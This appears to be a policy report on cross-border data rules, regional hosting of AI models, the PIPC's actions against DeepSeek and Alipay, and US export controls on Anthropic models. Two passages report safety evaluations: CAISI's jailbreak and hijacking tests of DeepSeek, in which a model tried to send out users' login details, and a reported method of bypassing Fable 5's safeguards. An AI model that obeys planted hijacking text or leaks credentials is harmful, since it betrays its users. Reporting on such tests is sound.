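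The Greek case supports this reading. A European authority with no special reputation for toughness made a request that was easy to meet, and DeepSeek met it in a week. South Korea's success shows that a regulator can quickly win modest changes from a company with no office in the country. Nobody knows whether DeepSeek would have agreed to store Korean data locally, because the PIPC never asked.

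DeepSeek's response may also have been less calculated than this suggests. Christakis and Raj point out that such a small company might have been overwhelmed by a dozen investigations at once. The PIPC was a single authority with a clear list of faults to fix, while DeepSeek had to answer each European authority separately. A short-staffed company might well have dealt with the clearest request first.

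The training opt-out that DeepSeek built for South Korea may have reached Europe anyway. Christakis and Raj could not find a clear way for Europeans to opt out of training. In a later article, Christakis quotes a right to opt out in DeepSeek's European policy and a setting in the service for turning training off. DeepSeek had introduced the Korean opt-out in March 2025, and extending it to other users would have taken little work. European complaints could also have prompted the change, and European regulators have yet to establish whether DeepSeek respects users' choices.

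The PIPC can now threaten larger penalties. Since September 2026 it has been able to impose punitive fines of up to 10% of turnover, and it plans to add recurring payments for companies that do not cooperate with investigations (안 and 최, 2026, *개보위원장 "개인신용정보 유출에 무거운 책임감"*). The new fines are mainly a response to large data leaks. Because they are based on turnover, they would deter a company with high sales more than one that gives its chatbot away, and the PIPC would still have to collect the money from a company based in China.

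## Can a transfer rule change the trained model itself?

DeepSeek changed its notices, settings and data flows for South Korea, but it did not have to change its model. In January 2025, three months before publishing its findings on DeepSeek, the PIPC ordered Alipay, a Chinese payments company, to destroy a credit-scoring model because the data behind it had left South Korea unlawfully. Lee and Swift (2025) called this a "rare cross-border enforcement move" in *South Korea redefines privacy accountability with Alipay as test case*.

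### The order against Alipay

The model estimated whether an Apple App Store customer had enough money to pay for purchases. Apple used the resulting non-sufficient funds (NSF) score to decide whether to approve a payment and whether to charge for purchases individually or in batches, according to Asia Business Daily's *Fintech Industry on Alert After Kakao Pay's Defeat*. Apple had hired Alipay to calculate the scores using data from Kakao Pay, a Korean payment service that people could link to their Apple accounts.

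According to PIPC (2025), Kakao Pay sent its users' data to Alipay three times between April and July 2018 so that Alipay could build the model. The data covered 24 items, including scrambled phone numbers and email addresses, account balances and the number of payments in the past week. From 27 June 2019 to 21 May 2024, Kakao Pay sent data every day, eventually covering about 40 million people, many of whom had Android phones and did not need an App Store score.

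The PIPC fined Kakao Pay 5.97 billion won (about $4.2 million) for sending the data abroad without users' consent. It fined Apple 2.4 billion won (about $1.7 million) for not telling users that Alipay was processing their data. It did not fine Alipay but ordered it to destroy the model. The PIPC reasoned that Alipay had built the model from unlawful transfers, so destroying it would deal with the root cause.

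If the PIPC had ordered Alipay only to delete the records, Alipay could have kept a working model made from them. According to the IAPP, the US Federal Trade Commission has occasionally required companies to delete algorithms, while European authorities have focused on the underlying data.

### Kakao Pay's lawsuit

Kakao Pay sued the PIPC, and the Seoul Administrative Court dismissed all its claims on 11 June 2026. The main dispute was whether Alipay had been Kakao Pay's contractor. A Korean company can usually outsource data processing without customers' consent, but it generally needs consent to give data to a third party for that party's own purposes.

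The court found that Alipay had worked for Apple, not Kakao Pay, and that Apple had benefited. Apple had received only the scores, so Kakao Pay could argue that it had never given Apple its customers' details. But the court found that the 24 data items and the score were in substance the same information, according to 박 (2026), in *[뉴스줌인]카카오페이 판결 후폭풍…금융권 위수탁 관행 흔들린다*. Users had agreed to the use of their data for identity checks and billing, but not for scoring, Sung (2026) reports in *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay*.

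Kakao Pay appealed on 24 June, still maintaining that giving data to Alipay was lawful outsourcing (손 (2026), *카카오페이 "알리페이 제공은 업무 위탁"…과징금 59억 판결에 항소*). It also faces a separate fine of about 13 billion won from the financial regulator and a police investigation (Kang (2026), *Court Ruling Not Yet Finalized*). The June ruling concerned only the PIPC's measures against Kakao Pay, so it did not test the order against Alipay. If Kakao Pay wins its appeal, the PIPC's reason for ordering the model destroyed will be much weaker.

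### Did Alipay destroy the model?

Neither the PIPC nor Alipay appears to have confirmed publicly that the model is gone. The PIPC's December 2025 review covered corrective measures due between October 2024 and June 2025, according to MLex's *South Korea flags 95% follow-through on privacy corrective orders* (2025), so it probably included the Alipay order. The PIPC said it was still checking three unnamed companies or organisations, Asia Business Daily reports. Alipay may be one of them, or it may have complied or submitted a plan to comply.

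Alipay had good reasons to obey. The daily transfers had stopped eight months before the order, so the model was no longer receiving fresh data, and Kakao Pay was the only Korean payment service whose users Alipay scored for Apple. Alipay probably lost little by destroying the model. A company in Alipay's group was also one of Kakao Pay's largest shareholders, which gave Alipay a reason to stay on good terms with Korean regulators. But officials in Seoul would struggle to prove that no copy remains on a server in Singapore or China.

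### Why a large language model is harder to reach

Alipay's model depended on one flow of data from a Korean company, Kakao Pay, and could not have been built without it. A company training a large language model, by contrast, collects text from much of the public internet, adds licensed archives and often uses its customers' chats.

Most of this text reaches the developer without a transfer in the legal sense, because direct collection and scraping usually fall outside the transfer rules. A regulator could still object to the training under other privacy rules, but it could not use the PIPC's argument that an unlawful transfer produced the model.

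One country's data are also a small part of a model's training data. Suppose a provider trained on the chats of 1.5 million Koreans who had each typed 2,000 words. Those 3 billion words would be 0.03% of a training set of 10 trillion words. Chats used in the last stages of training can have a disproportionate influence, but the provider could still have trained the model without them.

No one can identify the weights that hold the Korean data, because each piece of training text slightly adjusts a huge number of weights and later text adjusts them again. Developers can try to remove particular material from a trained model, but traces may survive. The surest way to remove it is to retrain the model without it, which can cost tens of millions of dollars or more for a leading model.

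The PIPC could instead order a developer to destroy the whole model, but the developer would then lose a product it sells worldwide. In the earlier formula, C would be the cost of replacing that product and P would be only the profit from South Korea, so almost any developer would rather leave the country. If the developer had already published the weights, destroying its own copy would not affect the copies other people had downloaded.

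The PIPC did not try this with DeepSeek, where it had identified no model built mainly from the prompts it wanted deleted.

The Kakao Pay ruling may still affect what goes into future models. 박 expects Korean financial companies to review their use of outside AI models for customer service, credit scoring and fraud detection. The companies had treated this as ordinary outsourcing, but they may now need customers' consent if a provider uses the data for its own purposes. An executive quoted by Asia Business Daily said contracts would have to stop foreign partners from using customer data to develop their own platforms.

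A provider can usually meet that demand by excluding the customer's data from training, and many already do so for businesses. This protects the bank's customers without changing the current model. Future versions would be trained on slightly less Korean text, which does not help a government that wants foreign models to work better in Korean.

### Do model weights contain personal data?

If a model's weights contain personal data, a regulator might be able to act against the model without finding an unlawful transfer. People could ask to have their data in the weights corrected or erased, and sending the weights abroad could itself be a transfer.

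Hamburg DPA's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (July 2024) argued that weights do not contain personal data, though it was a discussion paper meant to encourage debate, not a binding decision. A language model breaks text into fragments and learns how they tend to follow one another, and the data protection authority concluded that the trained model "lacks the necessary direct, targeted association to individuals", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024). The authority accepted that a chatbot built on the model could process personal data, for instance when it answers a question about someone.

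Denmark's authority took the same position. According to the law firm MoFo (2024), this means that people's privacy rights would apply to a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not to the model, and that unlawful training would not make later use of the model unlawful. A European regulator could fine a developer for how it trained a model and still be unable to stop a hospital from using that model.

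The EDPB (2024) disagreed in Opinion 28/2024, which Ireland's DPC had requested. It said models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous", and told authorities to examine each model separately. A later presentation (EDPB, 2025) explains that a model can count as anonymous if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data used in its training, either directly or by asking it questions. The opinion also says that, where proportionate, an authority may order a developer to erase a model it trained unlawfully. European regulators therefore have a possible basis for an order like South Korea's.

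The technical evidence favours the EDPB's approach. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (Nolte, Finck and Meding, 2025) cites research showing that models memorise some personal data, though imperfectly, and that higher-capacity models memorise more. If a model gives a private person's address whenever someone enters her name, it matters little to her that the address is spread across many of the model's parameters.

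The Swiss law firm VISCHER takes a middle position. It says that a model contains only the few personal details it memorised because they appeared often in training, and that the right prompt can retrieve them. Whether anyone is reasonably likely to enter such a prompt depends on the application. On this view, the same weights might contain personal data when they run a public chatbot but not when they run a tool that sorts invoices.

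The Hamburg authority may have abandoned its argument. Pesch (2025), a legal scholar, reports that two independent sources heard it explicitly do so at a Cologne court hearing on Meta's AI training. This account is second-hand, but even if it is wrong, the EDPB's opinion is the better guide to how European regulators will act.

Under the EDPB's position, organisations that use another company's model have new duties to check, and be able to show, that the developer did not build it unlawfully, according to the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch. An Italian hospital running a downloaded Chinese model would find this difficult, because developers rarely publish their full training data. As with transfers, the regulator can put pressure on the hospital much more easily than on the developer.

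Even if model weights contain personal data, privacy rights apply only to information about identifiable people. A woman could ask a developer to correct a false statement about her criminal record, and Nolte, Finck and Meding note that researchers can alter specific facts in a trained model. But she could not use the same right to change how the model describes a disputed border.

### Running a model locally does not change its behaviour

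The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, published an evaluation of DeepSeek in October 2025. CAISI ran the weights locally, so no filter on DeepSeek's servers could have changed the answers. Christakis reports that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models CAISI used for comparison. CAISI concluded that the censorship patterns appeared "baked into the model".

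The ratio alone does not show how common such answers were, since 8% versus 2% gives the same ratio as 80% versus 20%. CAISI also belongs to a government that competes with China over AI, and the test required a judgment about which statements were misleading. But anyone can download the same weights and repeat the test, and its design separates the effect of the weights from that of the service.

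CAISI also found security weaknesses in the weights. It tried 17 well-known jailbreaking methods, which are ways of wording a request to get past a model's refusals. DeepSeek's models complied with 94% to 100% of openly malicious requests, compared with 5% to 12% for the American models. In another test, models did tasks in a simulated environment containing text meant to hijack them. The most robust DeepSeek model tried to send out users' login details in 37% of cases, compared with an average of 4% for leading American models.

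These figures describe models from 2025, and newer versions may do better or worse, but a server's location does not affect the results. If a Kenyan ministry switches from DeepSeek's app to the same model on a computer in Nairobi, it stops sending its questions to China, but the model's answers about Taiwan and its security weaknesses still come from the same weights.

Chinese law probably helps explain the political answers, because it requires chatbots offered to the public in China to uphold "core socialist values". DeepSeek built its models under that rule and released the weights worldwide. China therefore influenced answers in countries where its law does not apply, which no smaller state has done with a transfer rule.

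### What someone with the weights can change

An organisation that holds the weights can train the model further on examples of the answers it wants. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 in this way to answer questions on subjects censored in China, and published the result as R1 1776. Such training costs far less than building a model from scratch, but it mainly corrects faults the organisation knows about. A government worried about how a model describes its country's history would have to write the questions and judge the answers itself.

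A host can also leave the weights unchanged and add standing instructions or a second program that checks each answer. This is quicker than changing them, and it can work for a model that refuses too little. If a model repeats propaganda, a filter can block the answer, but something else has to supply a better one.

These changes are possible because DeepSeek released its models under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to run, modify and redistribute them. Christakis counts more than 1,000 variants of R1 on Hugging Face and notes that researchers found some of them unsafe, including variants that can run arbitrary code when loaded. A transfer rule gives nobody the right to obtain or modify a model. A government could require an American company to keep every prompt in the government's own country and still have no access to the model's weights.

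A licence can also exclude a place because of its regulation. When Meta released its Llama 3.2 models in September 2024, it denied companies and individuals based in the EU the right to use the versions that could interpret images. Meta had earlier complained that European regulation was unpredictable.

Transfer rules can still encourage local changes indirectly. A hospital barred from sending records to China has a reason to download DeepSeek's weights, and it can then retrain the model on its own patients' questions. If DeepSeek did not release its next model, the hospital could keep using the old weights, but it would have no right to the new ones.

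## What regional hosting do AI companies offer, and which countries get it?

A hospital that is not allowed to send records abroad, and does not want to run an open-weight model itself, can buy access to a foreign model from a provider that promises to keep the data in a chosen country or region. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all sell such promises. They choose which countries to include, so their lists can be used to test whether strict data laws influence American AI companies. If the laws do, countries that have them should get local hosting earlier, or on better terms, than similar countries that don't.

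### How OpenAI's list grew

OpenAI started its regional hosting in Europe. From February 2025, new business and university customers could store their ChatGPT conversations there, according to OpenAI's *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025). Developers could also have requests processed in Europe through OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses to call its models.

By late October 2025, OpenAI offered data storage in ten regions: Europe (the European Economic Area and Switzerland), the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India, Australia and the United Arab Emirates. It published the full list in November in *Expanding data residency access to business customers worldwide* (2025), and said the aim was to help customers meet local regulations.

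Local computation for ChatGPT came later than local data storage and reached fewer places. In January 2026 OpenAI offered it to large customers in the United States and Europe. The UAE followed in August, before seven other countries where OpenAI already stored data.

The UAE got a weaker product than Europe and the United States, though the gap has narrowed since August. At first its customers could use only GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, and not the newer GPT-5.6 family, according to tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live*. They also had no image generation. In October, OpenAI's frequently updated help page, *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*, listed GPT-5.5 and one GPT-5.6 model for the UAE. By late November OpenAI listed the whole GPT-5.6 family and no longer named image generation among the missing features. European and American customers could use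 the GPT-6 models with local computation, but UAE customers still could not.

On 12 November 2026 OpenAI began offering in-country processing to Indian developers and businesses that use its API, having recently done the same in Australia and Japan, according to Rediff's *OpenAI Launches In-Country AI Processing For Indian Businesses* (2026). The Indian offer covers only one model, GPT-6 Luna. Makhana Mornings' *OpenAI’s India inference option changes one part of the enterprise AI decision* (2026) reports that customers need OpenAI's approval for an arrangement in which it doesn't keep their prompts, and that they can't use the tools OpenAI hosts. Eleven days after the launch, OpenAI's developer page *Your data* still listed all three countries for storage only, probably because nobody had updated it.

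### What the four companies offer

Customers who buy access to Claude models directly from Anthropic can keep computation in the United States or let it run anywhere, but they can store data only in the United States, according to Anthropic's *Data residency*. Customers who want another region have to buy Claude through a cloud company. Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* lists Europe, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India and Australia among the places available through Amazon, Google or both.

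Google lists 11 countries where customers can have Gemini models run locally, as well as EU-wide and US-wide options. Google Cloud's *Data residency* does not guarantee local processing in the Middle East, where Google's regional services run older models.

In November 2025 Microsoft promised local processing in 15 countries for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook. Australia, India, Japan and the United Kingdom were to get it by the end of 2025. The other 11, due in 2026, were Canada, Germany, Italy, Malaysia, Poland, South Africa, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, the UAE and the United States, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft strengthens its in-country data processing push with more sovereignty options*.

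| Offer and date of terms | Storage | Computation | Eligible customers | Models | Main exceptions | Extra price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, 26 Nov 2026 | Ten regions | US, Europe, UAE | Businesses and universities that OpenAI accepts | In the UAE, nothing newer than GPT-5.6 | File conversion, logins and routing may happen elsewhere | None for storage |
| OpenAI API, 23 Nov 2026 | Same ten regions | US, Europe, UAE; also India, Australia and Japan, by 12 Nov | Customers OpenAI approves | In India, GPT-6 Luna only | Account and usage data may go elsewhere | 10% for models released since 5 March 2026 |
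| Anthropic's own API, 4 Nov 2026 | US | US, or anywhere | API customers | Claude 4.6 and later | No region outside the US | 10% for US-only |
| Claude through Amazon or Google, 28 Nov 2026 | Europe, US, Asia-Pacific; Canada through Amazon | Same | Cloud customers | Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5 | Some features vary by cloud | 10% (price list of 31 Aug 2026) |
| Gemini through Google Cloud, undated | Location the customer chooses | 11 countries, EU-wide or US-wide | Cloud customers | Varies by country | No promise for global or Middle East services | 10% for Claude on the same cloud |
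| Microsoft 365 Copilot, Nov 2025 | EU for European customers | 15 countries promised by end of 2026 | Organisations | Those Microsoft uses in Copilot | A setting can send European computation outside the EU | — |

### What the promises leave out

OpenAI's commitment to local computation covers only the work done on graphics processors, the chips that run the model. Ordinary processors outside the region may still extract the text from an uploaded PDF or Word file. If a hospital in Abu Dhabi uploads a patient's letter as a PDF, OpenAI could convert it to text abroad and then run the model on that text in the UAE.

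ChatGPT Business, the version for smaller companies, offers less. Its customers have been able to choose storage in Europe since September 2026, according to ICTjournal's *OpenAI ouvre aux PME la résidence des données en Europe* (2026). But even for customers who choose Europe, OpenAI keeps a copy of every prompt and response in the United States for a limited time to check for abuse, and it does not promise to process their data locally (OpenAI's *Where your ChatGPT Business content is stored*).

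Customers who choose a region may also have to wait for new models. Google Cloud's *Data residency for Gemini Enterprise Standard and Plus Editions* advises customers to choose the global location unless they have security or regulatory reasons not to, because it has the latest models and features. An American customer also complained on Google's forum in April 2026, in *US Regions critical (not global endpoint)*, that Google offered Gemini 3.0 and 3.1 without any way to keep processing in the United States.

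A country that gets local computation can later lose it. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, another post on Google's forum, a company that runs a family wellness app in Canada said it relied on an older Gemini model that ran there. Google was phasing out that model, and the recommended replacements appeared to run only in the EU, in the United States or on the global service. Canadian law had not changed, but the company could no longer count on a current model that ran in Canada.

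Microsoft says its EU Data Boundary now covers AI processing from end to end, but it has also introduced "flex routing", which can send Copilot's computation outside the EU. In *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flex Routing*, the licensing consultancy schneider.im advises administrators to check whether the feature is on.

These offers are for organisations, the customers that transfer rules mostly bind, and not for ordinary consumers. Someone in Seoul with a personal ChatGPT subscription can't choose where OpenAI stores the chats or runs the model. In Google's Gemini app, an organisation's administrator can choose the EU, the United States or both, but individual users have no such setting, according to thenote.app's *Data regions support for the Gemini app now available*.

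### Who pays for a region?

AI companies charge API customers by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), in force from 31 August, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Suppose an insurer sends 2 billion tokens of claims documents in a month and gets 400 million tokens back:

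- Input: 2,000 million-token units × $10 = $20,000
- Output: 400 million-token units × $50 = $20,000
- Total: $40,000

If the insurer requires Anthropic to run the model only in the United States, the prices rise by 10% to $11 and $55, and the bill rises to $44,000. With Claude Sonnet 5, priced at $2 and $10, the same work would cost $8,000, or $8,800 with the restriction. Anthropic still charged the 10% premium in early November for Claude 4.6 and later models. OpenAI also adds 10% for its newer models.

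The premium is the same for regional processing through Amazon's and Google's clouds, wherever they offer it. An insurer in Tokyo would therefore also pay an extra $4,000 a month to keep this work in its region.

American customers pay the premium too, so it is not a charge for dealing with foreign regulators. It probably reflects lost flexibility, because a provider that can send requests anywhere can use spare computers in one part of the world when demand is high elsewhere, while a regional service is limited to the machines in its region. Lyall and Li (2026), in *Multi-region endpoints are available for Claude on Vertex AI*, describe Google's global service as having the most capacity and the lowest cost.

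When a regulator makes local companies keep data in the country, those companies, including banks and hospitals, pay most of the direct cost of the provider's compliance. That makes the demand easier for the provider to accept.

### What earns a country a place?

The strictness of a country's law is a poor predictor of whether computation happens there, as the countries below show. Some of Anthropic's cloud offers let the work move between data centres in the same part of the world, so it may not stay in one country.

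| Country | People | Rule keeping data at home | Companies offering or promising local or regional computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.4 billion | Payment data | All four |
| Japan | 123 million | None in general | All four |
| Australia | 27 million | Health records | All four |
| Canada | 41 million | None in general | Google, Microsoft, Anthropic through Amazon |
| South Korea | 52 million | None in general | Google, Anthropic through cloud companies |
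| Singapore | 6 million | None in general | Google, Anthropic through cloud companies |
| UAE | 11 million | Government, health and financial data | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| Brazil | 213 million | None in general | Google |
| Malaysia | 35 million | None in general | Microsoft |
| South Africa | 63 million | None in general | Microsoft |
| Indonesia | 280 million | Public bodies and some financial data | None named |
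| Rwanda | 14 million | All personal data, unless the authority permits storage abroad | None named |

Countries can get regional hosting without a strict law. Japan, Singapore and Canada have no general localisation mandate, and each has offers from at least two of the companies. A strict law is also not enough, since Rwanda has the strictest rule in the table and no offer. Russia's rule is strict too, but American AI services are restricted there anyway, so its absence from the lists is weak evidence about the effect of strict laws.

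Legal restrictions alone don't explain OpenAI's European storage either, because the Data Privacy Framework already let participating American companies receive European data when OpenAI introduced it. Customers may have wanted local storage in case the EU's Court of Justice struck down the framework, as it had its predecessors.

Laws still influence what customers ask for. Nitin Bawankule, who runs OpenAI's business sales in India, said that some Indian businesses had held back from using AI for important work because they needed the information processed in the country. This is consistent with transfer and storage rules working through local customers. But India's payments rule requires only local storage, so a bank that insists on processing payment data locally is asking for more than the central bank requires. Other regulators, the bank's clients or caution could explain the additional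 demand.

Population is a weak predictor of which countries get regional hosting. Indonesia has 25 times as many people as the UAE but no offer, while Singapore has two offers. Business spending power explains more. Singapore hosts the regional headquarters of many multinationals, and Japan and Australia have many large firms that could buy AI services.

Computing capacity best explains why the UAE came third on OpenAI's list for ChatGPT. OpenAI and its partners are building Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing centre in Abu Dhabi, and its first parts were coming into use around the August launch. Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users* attributes the UAE's place to both business demand and infrastructure. Some of that demand came from G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that is helping to build the centre and was already a customer for OpenAI's local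 storage.

The United Kingdom has a much larger economy than the UAE, but OpenAI offers only storage there for ChatGPT, not local computation. OpenAI had shelved its Stargate UK project by July 2026, according to *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's lists also show storage without local computation for South Korea, although the country's regulator got DeepSeek to change its service within weeks.

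A country needs more than an ordinary data centre to get local hosting of AI models. Google and Amazon have run cloud data centres in Jakarta for about five years. In the Middle East, Google offers regional services but doesn't promise where a model runs. Running a leading model for a whole country takes large numbers of AI chips, and providers have reason to put those where they expect the most paying customers.

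Twelve countries are too few to separate these causes properly, because rich countries tend to have both large business markets and many data centres. Companies may also place chips where their customers are, and those customers may be responding to the law. But if legal strictness were the main reason, Singapore would not have two offers while Rwanda has none.

The evidence of leverage is better in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues argue that American cloud companies expanded their "sovereign" services, which are more costly and complicated to run, to keep access to markets where governments were increasingly willing to replace them with local suppliers. That meets this report's definition of leverage, since the companies accepted costs they would probably have avoided otherwise. But the pressure came partly from public buyers, and a government can stop buying from a company without any transfer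 rule.

Some smaller states get a different kind of deal. By June 2026 OpenAI had 18 national partnerships, about half of which involved Stargate computing projects. In November it signed one with Chile to train civil servants and help local startups, according to OpenAI, although Chile is on none of its data residency lists. Iceland gave OpenAI access to high-quality local data in a partnership to preserve the Icelandic language. Iceland benefited from sharing this data, which a strict transfer rule would have made harder.

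### Would local hosting for consumers pay?

The compliance inequality can show whether a provider would lose money by giving consumers what it sells to businesses. If 200,000 people in a country each pay $20 a month for a foreign chatbot, the provider's revenue there is $48 million a year. If 30% of that is profit, the provider would lose $14.4 million a year by leaving, which is P in the inequality. The subscriber count, price and profit share are illustrative.

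Applying the 10% premium that OpenAI and Anthropic charge businesses to $48 million gives a sourced estimate of $4.8 million for C, the cost of complying. This could be too high, because subscriptions also cover staff and marketing, which don't cost more when the model runs locally. It could be far too low for a country without suitable data centres, because providers charge the premium where they already have machines.

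On these figures, P is three times C. If the government would certainly block the service after a refusal, the provider should comply unless it expects similar demands elsewhere to cost more than $9.6 million.

A provider that can refuse and keep operating gains by complying only if the chance of losing the market is above one in three. If it expects copycat demands to cost another $5 million, that chance must be above 68%.

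The size of the country makes no difference so far, because a 10% cost rises and falls with revenue. With 20,000 subscribers, P would still be three times C. Size matters when the provider also has to pay a fixed sum to open in a country, assumed here to be $5 million a year for installing machines, testing the service and supporting it. With 200,000 subscribers, the total cost is $9.8 million, and complying is still profitable if the alternative is certain exclusion. With 100,000 subscribers, P falls to $7.2 million and the cost to $7.4 million, so the provider would rather leave. The break-even point is about 104,000 subscribers.

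A provider that had to build its own data centre would need a much larger market. Five years of profit from the 200,000 subscribers would be $72 million. Mastercard's processing centre in India cost almost five times as much, although a payments centre is only a rough guide to the cost of running an AI model. A smaller state that can block the service is therefore more likely to get local computation if a cloud company already runs AI chips there or if the state helps to pay for them.

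## Does hosting a foreign model at home give a country control over it?

When a foreign provider runs its model inside a country, the host government gains authority over the building, the people who work there and the data it holds, but not control of the model. The provider still holds the weights, decides when to replace them with a newer version, and can switch the service off from abroad.

Suppose an American company opened a data centre near Nairobi, so that a user's question about blood pressure tablets never left Kenya. Kenya's data protection authority could inspect the site, a judge could order local staff to produce records, and the police could seize machines. The machines would hold the model's weights, but the provider could encrypt them and keep the keys in California. Even if Kenya obtained a working copy, it would have a single model that would become outdated, no right to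 updates, and a provider with a strong reason to leave.

International law recognises a state's authority over what happens on its territory and over what its own companies do abroad. Kenya, as the host, and the United States, as the provider's home state, could therefore both give orders about the same data centre.

### Who runs the data centres?

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, estimated how often a foreign government could have such a claim. In 2024 they used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to look for projects in 193 countries, and checked the results by hand. They found 775 existing or planned data centres, supercomputers and clouds outside the United States, together worth about $360 billion. Few projects publish their computing capacity, so they used investment as a rough substitute.

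| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company, in China or abroad | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Local company, outside China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | Negligible | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

The American share of investment could be anywhere from 48% to 84%, depending on which of the unidentified operators are American. The sample also includes projects that companies may never build, and it probably misses many in China. It ends before Stargate UAE and other very large AI projects of 2025 and 2026.

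These figures cover the companies that run the sites or sell cloud services from them, not the companies whose models run there. An American AI company can rent machines in a Kenyan-owned data centre and keep full control of its model, so requiring a local operator would not be enough to give Kenya control over the model.

An index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that about 70% of national AI projects had a foreign partner, and that four-fifths of those partners were American (cited in Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). *Sovereign by necessity?* also reports that the UAE accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for its large computing campus.

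### Can American authorities demand data stored abroad?

In 2013 American investigators obtained a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails, which the company kept in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and an appeals court ruled in its favor in 2016. The CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in March 2018, now requires communications and cloud companies under American jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it.

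The CLOUD Act requires investigators to have the same legal authority as for data in the United States, which for the contents of messages usually means a judge's warrant based on evidence of a crime. It does not permit bulk surveillance. The Act also lets a provider ask the court to cancel a demand about a foreign customer, but only if obeying would risk breaking the law of a country that has signed an agreement with the United States under the Act. Britain and Australia were the first to have such agreements. For other countries, the provider has to rely on the courts' general willingness to take foreign law into account.

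In June 2025, Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, told a French Senate inquiry into public procurement under oath that he could not guarantee Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the American government without the French authorities' agreement. He added that this had never happened. His answer is good evidence of Microsoft's legal position, since he had a strong commercial reason to give the guarantee, but it is not evidence that American investigators have taken French public data.

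AI companies face the same exposure. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* notes that the CLOUD Act covers Anthropic as an American company even when customers use Claude through Microsoft's cloud. European customers on that platform connected to an address in Sweden, but the computation could happen anywhere. A consultant to a big Dutch bank said the bank did not allow Claude on the platform for this reason.

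### What happened in June 2026?

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two closely related models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 was available to the public with extra safety restrictions, while only trusted partners could use Mythos 5 (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*).

Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone, though its other models kept working.

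The US government had learned of a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the method could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had seen the method find only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

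American allies got no exemption. The British government asked for one and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). EU officials took their case to the White House because Anthropic could not restore access on its own. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

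On 26 June the Commerce Department let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 began to return the next day with a new filter, which Anthropic said blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time. Mythos 5 returned first for selected American organisations.

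*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first.

### Did the copies hosted in Europe keep working?

Hosting Fable 5 in Europe did not give European countries control over it. On 11 June, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, was offering the model with computation either entirely in Stockholm or spread across its European data centres, as AWS's *Claude Fable 5* shows. About four hours after the Commerce Department's letter arrived, AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to the notice reproduced in Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026).

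Anthropic later said it was working to restore the model on all three clouds, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, so Google's and Microsoft's cloud customers almost certainly lost access too. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that the legal duty fell on the model's supplier, so neither the cloud companies nor their customers could avoid the suspension. Access ended even though the machines in Stockholm still worked and Swedish law had not changed.

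The European options had not returned by November. *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), by the Japanese IT company Classmethod, reports that Fable 5 was listed in Ireland and Tokyo on 1 July, but the only request that succeeded was processed in the United States. On 26 July, and still on 4 November, AWS offered its European customers only a version that could run anywhere in the world. AWS gave no reason, and a shortage of chips could explain the change as well as American policy could. A European bank that had to keep its computation in Europe could have used Fable 5 through AWS for three days in June but not afterwards.

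### Was the order legal?

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which lets officials tell one company, without public notice, that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. The first is a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second concerns exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, which fits badly with an order that covers every foreign national.

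Lawyers disagreed most about whether answering a foreigner's prompt is an export, since the user receives text and not the model's weights. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the US Commerce Department advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked the power to control it.

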